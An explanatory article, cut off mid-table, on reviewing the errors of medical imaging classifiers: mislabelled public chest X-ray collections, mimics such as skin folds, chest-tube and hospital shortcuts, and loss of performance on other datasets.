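# Reviewing the errors of medical imaging AI to find wrong labels, damaged inputs and biased patient samples

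## Why a model and its label can disagree

Medical imaging AI is software that searches X-rays, scans, microscope slides and photographs of the skin or eye for signs of disease. Much of it consists of classifiers, which take in an image and return a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a given condition. The software flags the image if the score passes a chosen threshold. Developers evaluate a classifier by comparing its output with recorded answers, known as the reference standard or, in many papers, the ground truth. The recorded answer for an image is its label.

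When a model's output differs from the label, the usual scoring counts it as the model's error. The model may be wrong, but the label may be wrong instead, the image may be damaged or unsuitable, or the cohort (the patients whose images make up the training or test set, and how they were chosen) may have led the model to learn the wrong thing or the test to measure the wrong thing. Since 2017, clinicians have developed ways to distinguish these cases. The main one is the error audit, a systematic review of a model's errors to find what they have in common. A written procedure for it was developed in the early 2020s.

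### Training and scoring a classifier

Pneumothorax, air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, is a useful example because it can be an emergency but shows only a slight sign on an X-ray. The air lets the lung shrink inward, and the lung's edge appears as a fine line with a dark area beyond it. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, built a detector from 13,292 images at the University of California, San Francisco. Six radiologists graded pneumothorax in each lung as absent, trace, small, moderate or large. The team used 70% of the images for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

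To train a neural network, a program runs a batch of images through it, measures how far its scores are from the labels, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the difference. Over many rounds, the network learns patterns that predict the labels, but the procedure doesn't restrict it to patterns that a doctor would accept as signs of disease. Taylor and colleagues trained 7,475 versions with different settings, used the validation set to choose two, and only then ran those two on the test set.

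The team tested the version with fewer false alarms on 1,701 images. They left out small pneumothoraces and counted trace ones as negative.

| | Label: moderate or large pneumothorax | Label: none or trace |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 118 true positives | 49 false positives |
| Model does not flag it | 30 false negatives | 1,504 true negatives |

A false positive is a finding that the model reports but that is absent from the label, and a false negative is a labelled finding that the model misses. Sensitivity is the share of labelled cases that the model finds, here 118 of 148, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative images that it leaves unflagged, here 1,504 of 1,553, or 97%. Both depend on the threshold, and a lower one catches more pneumothoraces but causes more false alarms. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, summarizes performance across all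 thresholds. It equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This model's AUC was 0.96.

Someone reviewing the alarms will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that really are positive. In the test set it was 118 of 167, or 71%, but pneumothorax was unusually common in that set. Among 10,000 X-rays of which 1% show a pneumothorax, the same model would find 80 of the 100 cases and also flag about 3% of the other 9,900, or 297 images. Only 21% of its alarms would be right. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* found the same effect in a commercial product. With pneumothorax on 2% of the X-rays, a specificity of 95% meant more than three false alarms for every correct one.

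### Where labels come from

All of these measures assume the label is correct, and how safe that assumption is depends on where the label came from. Taylor and colleagues had radiologists look at every image again, which is slow, and their standard was still the readers' consensus, without patient follow-up. A faster method is to have a program extract labels from existing radiology reports. The US National Institutes of Health labelled its public ChestX-ray14 collection of more than 112,000 images this way, and Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate that its pneumothorax labels match a radiologist's review only about 60% of the time.

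Even a perfect extraction program would copy the mistakes in the reports. Monti, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of an artificial intelligence model for the detection of pneumothorax*, compared X-ray reports with same-day CT scans, which show the chest in cross-section. Labels taken from those reports would have missed about 27% of the pneumothoraces and recorded one in about 15% of the patients who had none. The cases were probably harder than average, since all the patients had a suspected pneumothorax and a CT scan. The AI system in the study was about as accurate overall as the reports (74% against 77%), so in such a group a disagreement between the two is weak evidence of which is wrong.

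CT makes a better reference standard, but a label based on CT can be right about the patient and still describe something the X-ray does not show. In *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia*, a 2020 evaluation, 24 of the 83 patients with pneumonia had a form not visible on their X-ray. The software's AUC was 0.861 for all pneumonia and 0.936 for visible pneumonia.

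### Four explanations for one false positive

Suppose that a model flags a pneumothorax on a portable X-ray from an intensive care unit, and the label says there is none.

The model may have mistaken a skin fold for a collapsed lung. Loose skin can bunch up between the patient and the detector plate, and the edge of the fold casts a line much like the edge of a collapsed lung. Radiopaedia's *Skinfold artifact*, an entry in an online radiology reference, notes that folds are common on portable X-rays because patients slide down after staff have positioned the plate. Radiologists check whether blood vessels continue beyond the line, as they usually do with a skin fold, or stop at it, as they usually do with a collapsed lung. A fold's line may also continue outside the chest cavity or end abruptly, and according to *Pseudo-Pneumothorax Due to Skin Folds in a Patient With Pneumonia*, its shadow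 tends to be broader. *A Skinfold Imitating a Pneumothorax* describes a harder case, in which the upper part of the fold curved like a real lung edge. It could be identified as a fold only because the line faded out near the chest wall and vessels were visible beyond it.

The line may instead be a real pneumothorax that the report omitted. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its findings with the reports on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions and found discrepancies in 5,289. An outside radiologist reviewed all of these and found 47 with clinically relevant findings that the reports had not mentioned. That is under 1% of the discrepancies, but it understates the number of incomplete labels because the review grouped real findings of no clinical importance with the software's mistakes. Vague wording also contributed to the discrepancies.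 In a random tenth of the discrepant reports, 17.8% used phrases such as "known extensive disease", which no program can turn into a reliable list of findings.

A blinded second read distinguishes a skin fold that the model mistook for a pneumothorax from a real pneumothorax that the report omitted. A radiologist reads the X-ray without knowing the report or the model's output, and a CT or later X-rays can settle cases where the X-ray is inconclusive. Blinding can be partial. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, two lead radiologists judged AI-flagged discrepancies without knowing who had written the original report. This prevents deference to a colleague from affecting the verdict, but it does not remove the expectations that come from reviewing only flagged cases. To remove those, the organiser has to mix in images on which the model and label agreed.

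Some images stay ambiguous no matter how many people read them. Reddy's *When Accuracy is Not Enough* describes an X-ray with borderline lung markings, shallow breathing and motion blur. The X-ray is labeled as showing no fluid in the lungs, the model predicts a little, and competent radiologists could reasonably agree with either. An audit that must attribute every disagreement to a model error or a wrong label will misclassify such cases.

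When an image is badly processed, the radiologist may have labelled a different picture from the one the model received. Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which holds the full-resolution image together with data about the patient and the machine. Models often receive a reduced copy. Taylor and colleagues converted their files to 8-bit grey JPEGs, discarded extreme brightness values, squashed each image into a square and shrank it to 512 by 512 pixels. They chose that size because their own radiologists had trouble seeing pneumothoraces at 256 by 256. A fault at any of these steps can erase a lung edge or create a false one. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the original file with the copy that the model received. If a lung edge appears only in the copy, the processing created it. The second reader should also work from the original, because the copy would expose them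 to the same fault.

An intact file can still hold an unsuitable image. Of the 21 false positives in the 2020 pneumonia evaluation, six came from shirt lettering that showed up on the X-ray and one from a protective shield over the abdomen. Whether to call these unsuitable images or model errors depends partly on the device's intended use (the stated task, patients, images and users it is designed for). If the instructions require patients to undress to the waist, the hospital made the mistake, but if they do not mention clothing, the developer has a problem to fix. What counts as a miss also depends on the intended use. Taylor and colleagues meant their model to move larger pneumothoraces up a reading list overnight. When they added small ones to the test, the sensitivity of the version in the table fell from 80% to 45%. That drop would be alarming in a tool for ruling out pneumothorax but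 was expected in this one. Auditors cannot always look up the intended use, because many manufacturers still do not publish it, according to *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025).

The remaining possibility is that the model responded to the intensive-care equipment. Doctors treat many pneumothoraces by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, so tubes and pneumothoraces tend to appear in the same images. This makes the tube a confounder, a feature that is linked to the diagnosis in the data without being a sign of the disease. It becomes a shortcut if the model learns to rely on it instead of on signs of the disease. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found tubes in 75% of their images with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of those without any. One of their algorithms had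 an AUC of 0.77 for pneumothoraces with a tube in place. For those without one, the AUC was 0.60, which is not far above guessing, although an alarm could help these untreated patients most.

A radiologist can see a chest tube in an X-ray but can't tell from that image alone whether the tube produced the model's score. Reviewers can test this by comparing error rates across groups, such as X-rays without pneumothorax that do and do not contain a tube, or X-rays from different hospitals, wards or scanners. If false positives are more common in the X-rays with tubes, the model is probably using the tube as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax.

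However, the groups being compared must separate the possible causes of error. Taylor and colleagues kept trace pneumothoraces among their negatives to give the model more examples of tubes without the diagnosis. The more sensitive of their two versions flagged 19% of the trace images and 8% of the images with no pneumothorax. The difference could be due to the tubes or to the faint air in the trace images. To find out which, both groups would have to be split further by whether a tube was present.

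### Mimics on both sides of the comparison

A clinical mimic is a harmless or different condition, a normal structure or an artefact that looks like the target disease. Skin folds, creased bed sheets, clothing, pleural cysts and the inner edge of the shoulder blade can all look like a pneumothorax. When the label is right, a model that mistakes a mimic for the disease produces an ordinary false positive. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 false positives from one commercial product, 10 of which were skin folds.

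People who label chest X-rays can also mistake a skin fold for a pneumothorax. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Misinterpretation of a skin fold artifact as pneumothorax on the chest x-ray*, report this happening with a trauma patient in Korea. It is less clear how often it happens. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, showed 18 readers a set of X-rays chosen to include many skin folds. Without AI help, junior readers had a false-positive rate of 5% on X-rays with a fold and 3% on those without, while senior readers had a rate of 1% on both. Folds had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. So it probably matters a good deal whether a data set's labels came from experienced radiologists or from whichever reader was on duty.

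When a mimic is labeled as disease, it distorts the model's score in ways that are hard to spot. Suppose an image of a skin fold is labeled as a pneumothorax. If a model correctly does not flag it, the result counts as a false negative. If a model flags it, the result counts as a true positive, and a review limited to disagreements will miss the error because the model and label agree. With enough such images in the training set, a network will learn to classify skin folds as pneumothoraces, and a test set with the same flaw will count those answers as correct. A reference standard without this weakness, such as CT, avoids the problem because a skin fold on CT does not look like air around the lung.

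### Counting errors and sorting them

It is hard to judge harm from an error rate without looking at the errors themselves. The product that Nakamura and colleagues tested missed 38 of 114 pneumothoraces, but 37 of the 38 were small, at most 35 millimetres across on CT, a size that doctors can often watch without inserting a tube. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in one group of patients. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe a hip-fracture detector that was wrong in 2.5% of all cases and in 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints. They call this a failure mode, a kind of error that recurs whenever certain conditions are present. Reddy writes that a department can absorb the occasional random false alarm, whereas a failure that recurs in the same clinical situation will keep hurting the same sort of patient. Even errors that are harmless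 individually can add up to harm if there are enough of them.

To identify a failure mode, reviewers need to compare the software's errors with the cases it got right. In the Nakamura study, there was a chest tube on the same side in 42% of the 38 pneumothoraces that the software missed and 45% of the 76 it detected, so tubes evidently made little difference to detection. A reviewer who saw only the missed cases might well have blamed the tubes. This comparison cannot show whether tubes cause false alarms in patients without a pneumothorax. Patient rotation seemed to matter more. The patient was rotated in 21% of the missed cases and 9% of the detected ones, and after adjustment for the size of the pneumothorax and other factors, rotation reduced the odds of detection by more than four-fifths.

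Correct results also need review. A model may flag a real pneumothorax because of the chest tube beside it, and every measure in use will count the result as correct. Liu and colleagues still class this as an error, because an output based on flawed grounds carries a high risk of future mistakes.

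## 2017 to 2019: radiologists check the labels of public X-ray collections

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14 in 2017, with 112,120 chest X-rays and labels for 14 findings, including pneumonia, pneumothorax, lung nodules and fluid around the lungs. The largest earlier collection, OpenI, had 7,470 X-rays. The release allowed research groups to train large networks without access to a hospital's archive, and many used the supplied labels both for training and as the reference standard. Radiologists who looked through the images found that many of the labels did not match the images.

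### How a program turned reports into labels

Online workers are often paid to label photographs, but labelling X-rays takes medical training, so the NIH team used the reports that radiologists had already written for patient care. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which the team first applied to eight findings and 108,948 images and then extended to 14 findings.

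Their program searched the findings and conclusion of each report for disease terms. Two existing text tools matched phrases to codes in a medical vocabulary, so "left pneumothorax" and "chronic pneumothorax" both counted as pneumothorax. The team merged both tools' results to miss as few mentions as possible.

Radiologists name many diseases only to rule them out, so the program then had to discard negated terms. In a phrase such as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", simple text matching may apply "clear of" to the first disease only. The NIH program parsed the sentence's grammar to connect "clear of" to all three. Other hand-written rules removed hedged mentions, such as those following "may represent" or "cannot exclude". If no disease remained, the program labeled the image normal.

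To check the labels, the team had two people annotate 900 randomly chosen reports for the 14 findings. Of the labels the program assigned, 94% agreed with the annotators, and the program also found 94% of the findings the annotators marked. Both figures compare the labels with the reports, not with the images. A radiologist looked at 983 of the images, but was asked to draw a box around a finding the label already named, not to decide whether it was there.

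Two larger collections followed in 2019. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 224,316 chest X-rays, and *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) has 377,110 from a Boston hospital. Programs again extracted the labels from reports, in 14 categories for each collection. According to *Structured dataset documentation* (2021), radiologists compiled the list of phrases for the CheXpert program, and its makers compared its output with labels that radiologists had extracted by hand. Besides marking a finding as present or absent, the program could mark it "uncertain" if the report hedged.

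### What gets lost between image and label

Negation kept causing errors despite the grammar rules. One sample report in the paper by Wang and colleagues describes lungs that are "clear without infiltrate or effusion". (An infiltrate is a hazy white area that can mean infection, fluid or several other things.) The program correctly omitted the Effusion label but still gave the image an Infiltration label. Another sample report ends with "infiltrates and effusions decreasing", but its image has no Effusion label. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes a MIMIC-CXR report that concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" but produced a Pneumonia label.

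Findings that a radiologist was unsure about do not fit a yes-or-no label. The NIH rules removed them, so a patient whose report raised a concern for pneumonia could end up in the same group as a patient with clear lungs. CheXpert puts them in a third category, "uncertain", but a developer who wants a yes-or-no classifier still has to count them as positive, count them as negative or leave them out, and each choice gives a different reference standard.

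The labels also changed when the text-mining program changed. Between the releases with eight and 14 findings, the number of images grew by 3% and the number of patients fell slightly. But the number of images labelled with atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) nearly doubled, from 5,789 to 11,535, and the number labelled with a nodule more than tripled, from 1,971 to 6,323. Most of the increase probably came from the revised text mining.

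A report also covers a whole examination, which often includes a front view and a side view. In MIMIC-CXR, 227,827 examinations supplied the labels for all 377,110 images. A small amount of fluid behind the lung may be visible only in the side view, but the front view receives the same label. A model that finds no fluid in the front view has made no mistake, just as it makes none when it misses pneumonia that is visible only on CT.

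Some labels cover more than one condition. The NIH vocabulary list put pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) in the same Effusion class as fluid around the lungs. A network trained on that class has to learn two unrelated appearances as one label, and reviewers cannot tell from its score which of the two it detects.

Radiologists also leave gaps in their reports. They write each one to answer a question from the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and often omit findings that are old, already known or irrelevant to that question. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) treats this as a basic limit of labels taken from reports. For a patient in intensive care who has an X-ray every morning, the radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since yesterday. The image may show fluid and a partly collapsed lung but get no label for either, so a model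 that correctly detects both is counted as having made two false positives.

### Checking ChestX-ray14 by eye

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner published a first review of ChestX-ray14 in a blog post on 18 December 2017. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces a figure from the post that shows X-rays labelled with atelectasis. Red boxes mark wrong labels and orange boxes mark doubtful ones.

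For the 2019 paper, Oakden-Rayner took 50 images for each of the 14 labels and judged whether the finding was visible. The share of labels confirmed this way was mostly between 10% and 30% lower than in the NIH team's comparison with reports. With 50 images per label, each estimate has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the labels is less reliable than the overall gap. Because the images were sampled by label, the review measures how often an assigned label is wrong, but not how many findings have no label.

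One radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, checked the labels using only the images, and radiologists often disagree about chest X-rays. Harvey (2018), in *separating the art of medicine from artificial intelligence*, cites a study in which the readers' kappa was 0.2, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A second radiologist or the patient's CT scan might therefore have confirmed some of the labels that Oakden-Rayner rejected.

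That objection has little force against the result for emphysema, which was the most striking. Pulmonary emphysema is lasting damage to the air sacs of the lung, usually from smoking. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury, an operation or the insertion of a chest tube. A radiologist would rarely confuse the two, because air under the skin appears as dark streaks in the soft tissue outside the ribs. Of the images labelled with emphysema that Oakden-Rayner reviewed, 86% showed air under the skin. If the sample is representative, so do roughly 2,000 of the collection's 2,516 images with that label.

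In the NIH team's own check, the emphysema labels had a precision of 100%, meaning that the annotators agreed with every one. The reports did contain the word, but nobody had asked which kind of emphysema it referred to. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 then reached an AUC of 0.83 for emphysema, its second-best result among the 14 findings. It had probably learned to detect air under the skin rather than the chronic lung disease. The test labels also mixed the two conditions, so a reader could not see this from the score and would have concluded that the network was fairly good at detecting the lung disease.

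### "Abnormal" bones in MURA

Oakden-Rayner also reviewed 714 cases from MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 X-rays of the arm, from the shoulder to the fingers. Radiologists had marked each examination as normal or abnormal when they read it for patient care, so the labels did not depend on text mining.

The labels were more accurate than those of ChestX-ray14, but their accuracy varied with the condition. The "abnormal" label covered 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the joints with degenerative disease (age-related wear), probably because many radiologists regard moderate wear as normal in an older patient. That is sensible in a clinic, but it means that two similar joints in the data set can have opposite labels, and a model that flags both will be marked wrong on one of them.

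A model trained on MURA can do much worse on some types of abnormality than its overall score suggests. *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya, 2020) cites an analysis in which such models had an AUC of 0.91 for telling abnormal images from normal ones. After the researchers relabelled the images by type of abnormality, the AUC was 0.98 for metal hardware such as plates and screws, 0.86 for fractures and 0.76 for degenerative joints. This is hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which the model does much worse than its average. Inconsistent labels probably contributed to the low AUC for degenerative joints, because many of them would have been labelled normal in the training set. ChestX-ray14 also has hidden subgroups, such as pneumothoraces already treated with a chest drain.

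### Noisy labels in training and in testing

The NIH documentation, as reproduced in RWTH Aachen's *NIH Chest X-Ray Dataset*, describes the labels as probably more than 90% accurate and "suitable for weakly-supervised learning", which means training on labels that are known to be rough. An accuracy of 90% is easy to reach for rare findings. Only 227 of the 112,120 images have a hernia label, so a program that never assigned one would still match the existing hernia labels more than 99% of the time.

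The claim about training is more plausible. If the wrong labels fall at random, the weight adjustments they cause point in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct labels all push the network towards the same pattern. With enough images, a network can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from. The adjustments don't cancel out in this way when the errors are systematic, as they are with the mislabelled skin folds and the emphysema labels.

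More accurate labels also seem to help in practice. Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time* describes an experiment by James Hallinan and colleagues in Singapore, in which four radiologists relabelled ChestX-ray14 for pneumothorax. The team trained three types of network on both the original and the new labels. The networks trained on the radiologists' labels did better on images from outside the NIH. The number of positive labels barely changed, from 5,302 to 5,138, but many individual labels could still have changed, because removing a false positive and adding a missed case leaves the total the same.

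Wrong labels are less tolerable in a test set than in training data. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 of them are labelled as pneumothorax but only 60 of those show one, and the other 900 labels are correct. That 60% is close to the estimate for ChestX-ray14 that Taylor and colleagues cite. A model that gave the right answer for every image would flag 60 and have a measured sensitivity of 60%. A model that had learned the labelling errors and flagged all 100 would score 100%, although 40 of those would be false positives. Adding more images of the same kind would make both scores more precise but no more accurate.

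Purely random errors do less damage because they tend to lower all models' scores by similar amounts and may leave the ranking unchanged. But a developer would have to inspect the images to know that the errors are random.

*Structured dataset documentation* explains that CheXpert used program labels for its training images, while several radiologists labeled the validation and test images. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes new labels for ChestX-ray14 from adjudication, in which a panel of readers settles the cases on which its members differ. In one example, the individual readers missed a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung that both the panel and Google's model identified. If a single reader had supplied the reference standard, the model's correct answer would have counted as a false positive. Algorithms that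 pick out suspicious labels for such a panel came into wider use after 2021.

### How the later collections fared in 2025

Rafferty and Rajan checked whether the newer collections had better labels. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first radiologist | MIMIC-CXR, second radiologist | CheXpert, first radiologist | CheXpert, second radiologist |
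|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Overall, the radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with about half of the CheXpert labels. The sample gave rare findings the same weight as common ones, so these figures don't estimate accuracy for the whole collections. With 20 images in each cell, the true rate behind a figure of 40% could easily be 20% or 60%.

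The lung cancer row partly reflects the study's choice of label. Neither collection has a lung cancer label, so Rafferty and Rajan used the "lung lesion" label for it, on a consultant radiologist's advice. That label also covers harmless nodules. A radiologist who rejects "lung cancer" for a harmless nodule is correcting the new name and not necessarily the original label.

The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. In nearly all these cases, one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. One such image came from a patient with a broken rib, whose report described a small effusion. The hospital had taken a front and a side view, so whoever wrote the report may have had better evidence than the reviewer who saw no effusion.

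To find out where the errors came from, the researchers checked the original report for every image on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. The report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and in 61 of about 70 in MIMIC-CXR (the published counts do not add up exactly). This suggests that the hospital radiologists had usually been right and the text program had misread their reports.

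That misreading rate is far higher than the 6% or so that the NIH team measured for its own program, and chance alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the reason may be how the program handled hedged phrases. One image in the study was labeled Pneumonia, but its report found "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". A program could plausibly class that phrase as uncertain, and a later step that counts uncertain cases as positive would then label the image Pneumonia.

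### Labels from large language models

If most of the errors come from misread reports, better software should remove them. Large language models are well suited to this because they process the whole report at once and do not need a separate rule for each way of ruling out pneumonia. They should also distinguish the two kinds of emphysema in most reports, since a radiologist who describes air under the skin will usually mention the chest wall or the neck.

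A language model would still leave some errors. It cannot extract a finding that the radiologist never wrote down, and it cannot tell from the text whether fluid was visible on the front view or only on the side view. It may also add a diagnosis that the radiologist deliberately withheld. For example, it might label a report of fever and a hazy area in one lung as pneumonia. That is a reasonable guess, but the label would not record the radiologist's opinion.

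Labels extracted by a language model therefore need to be checked against the reports, to find extraction mistakes, and against the images, to find errors and omissions in the reports. In 2017 the NIH team checked its labels only against the reports. A language model could score perfectly on that check and still produce labels that are wrong about the patient.

Only the NIH can improve the ChestX-ray14 labels by extracting them again from the original radiology reports. According to the dataset's documentation, those reports are not meant for public release, so everyone else has to correct the labels by looking at the images again.

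### Moving a model to another collection

Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven types of network on each of four collections and tested them on all four. The fourth collection was PadChest, 160,868 X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the six labels, for DenseNet-161, which did best on its own collection in three of the four cases.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
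|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Several of the results on unfamiliar collections are no better than guessing. The same program labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, yet the score of the network trained on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when it was tested on CheXpert, so differences in labelling cannot be the main cause in every case. The images, the patients or the way each hospital processed its files must account for much of that drop.

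The choice of threshold made the problem worse. The researchers set each threshold on the training collection and kept it for the others, as a hospital would with a finished product. When they applied the network trained on CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity rose from 71% to 93%, but its specificity fell from 72% to 24%, meaning it flagged about three-quarters of the images that should have been negative.

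The study concludes that the pairing of training and test collections matters more than the type of network, but its figures are less clear. Among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, DenseNet-161 had an AUC of 0.49 and ResNet101 had 0.86. The researchers used one random seed for all the training runs, so readers cannot tell how much of such a gap is due to chance.

Performance also varied between groups of patients within a collection. DenseNet-161 did better on men than on women in all three collections that record sex, and best on patients aged 40 to 64. In CheXpert, its AUC was 0.88 for that age group and 0.60 for patients under 40. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the differences to the number of patients from each group in the training data. PadChest does not fit that explanation well. Most of its patients are over 65, yet the AUC was 0.82 for them and 0.97 for those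 aged 40 to 64. The AUC was also higher for men, although most of the patients are women.

Finally, the researchers trained a network to identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from, using only the image. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network correctly identified 90% of the CheXpert images and nearly all of the others. Printed markers, scanner settings and differences in file processing could have revealed the source. A network trained to detect disease could rely on the same clues instead of signs of disease.

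## 2018 to 2021: models found to be reading the hospital instead of the disease

The hospital an X-ray came from can help a network predict a diagnosis only if the diagnosis is more common at some hospitals than at others. This is usually the case in pooled data, because hospitals treat different patients. Between 2018 and 2021, several teams showed that networks use these differences. The teams also developed tests to distinguish errors caused by a badly chosen cohort from errors caused by a disease that is hard to see.

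### How two hospitals create a shortcut

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats many very ill patients, and Hospital B mostly sees outpatients.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 | 640 |
| Hospital B | 40 | 960 |

A program that recognised only the hospital and ignored the lungs would still reach an AUC of 0.75. It would give every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low one. Its AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without, counting ties as half. The X-ray with pneumonia comes from A 90% of the time (360 of 400) and the one without comes from B 60% of the time (960 of 1,600), so the program ranks the pair correctly in 54% of draws. In another 42%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the scores tie. The AUC is therefore 0.54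 + 0.21 = 0.75.

Testing on held-out images from the pooled data misses the problem because they have the same mix of hospitals as the training images, but the AUC drops to 0.5 when each hospital is tested separately. The errors also split by hospital, with all 640 false positives coming from hospital A and all 40 false negatives from hospital B. A real network usually learns some signs of disease as well, so this pattern is weaker in its errors.

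### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays: the NIH collection, 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Mount Sinai had labelled 34.2% of its images with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH collection and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table shows the AUCs.

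| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections (bottom row) had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same images separated by hospital. Much of its apparent skill came from giving Mount Sinai's X-rays higher scores than the NIH's. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

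In Indiana, the same network dropped to 0.815 but still did better than the other two. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences between the networks could be due to chance. Pooling the hospitals therefore made the internal test a poor guide to the network's performance elsewhere, but did not clearly make the network worse at finding pneumonia.

The team trained another network solely to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 96% of those from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the source.

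A network also identified, without error, whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital can predict disease from where the X-ray was taken. The researchers learned how the network distinguished the departments only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files were stored with inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

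In the most convincing experiment, Zech and colleagues varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
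| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two rates differed, the better the network appeared to perform on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. When the rates were equal, its performance was mediocre everywhere, as one would expect if it was detecting pneumonia with limited success.

Different labelling rules can widen the gap in recorded disease between hospitals, and so strengthen the shortcut. Mount Sinai's text program recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, whereas the NIH program was designed to discard hedged mentions. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% probably comes from these rules rather than from the patients.

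Individual images can show a model using the shortcut. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post, presents an X-ray as a heatmap, with colours marking the areas that raised or lowered a network's score. Signs of pneumonia in the upper right lung lowered the score, but the word "PORTABLE" in one corner and the markers in another raised it, and the image still ranked in the 88th percentile for pneumonia risk.

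### Hip fractures predicted from hospital routine

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them labelled as fractures. It tested whether a network could predict the fracture and 19 other facts from the image, including the patient's age, the scanner and the day of the week. The network did better than chance on all 20. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for whether the X-ray had been ordered as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

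The hospital's process data alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on this. This was the first sign that the image model's AUC of 0.78 might not simply reflect how hard fractures are to see. The team then matched each of the 207 test images with a fracture to a similar patient's X-ray without one, using progressively stricter definitions of "similar".

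| How the team chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
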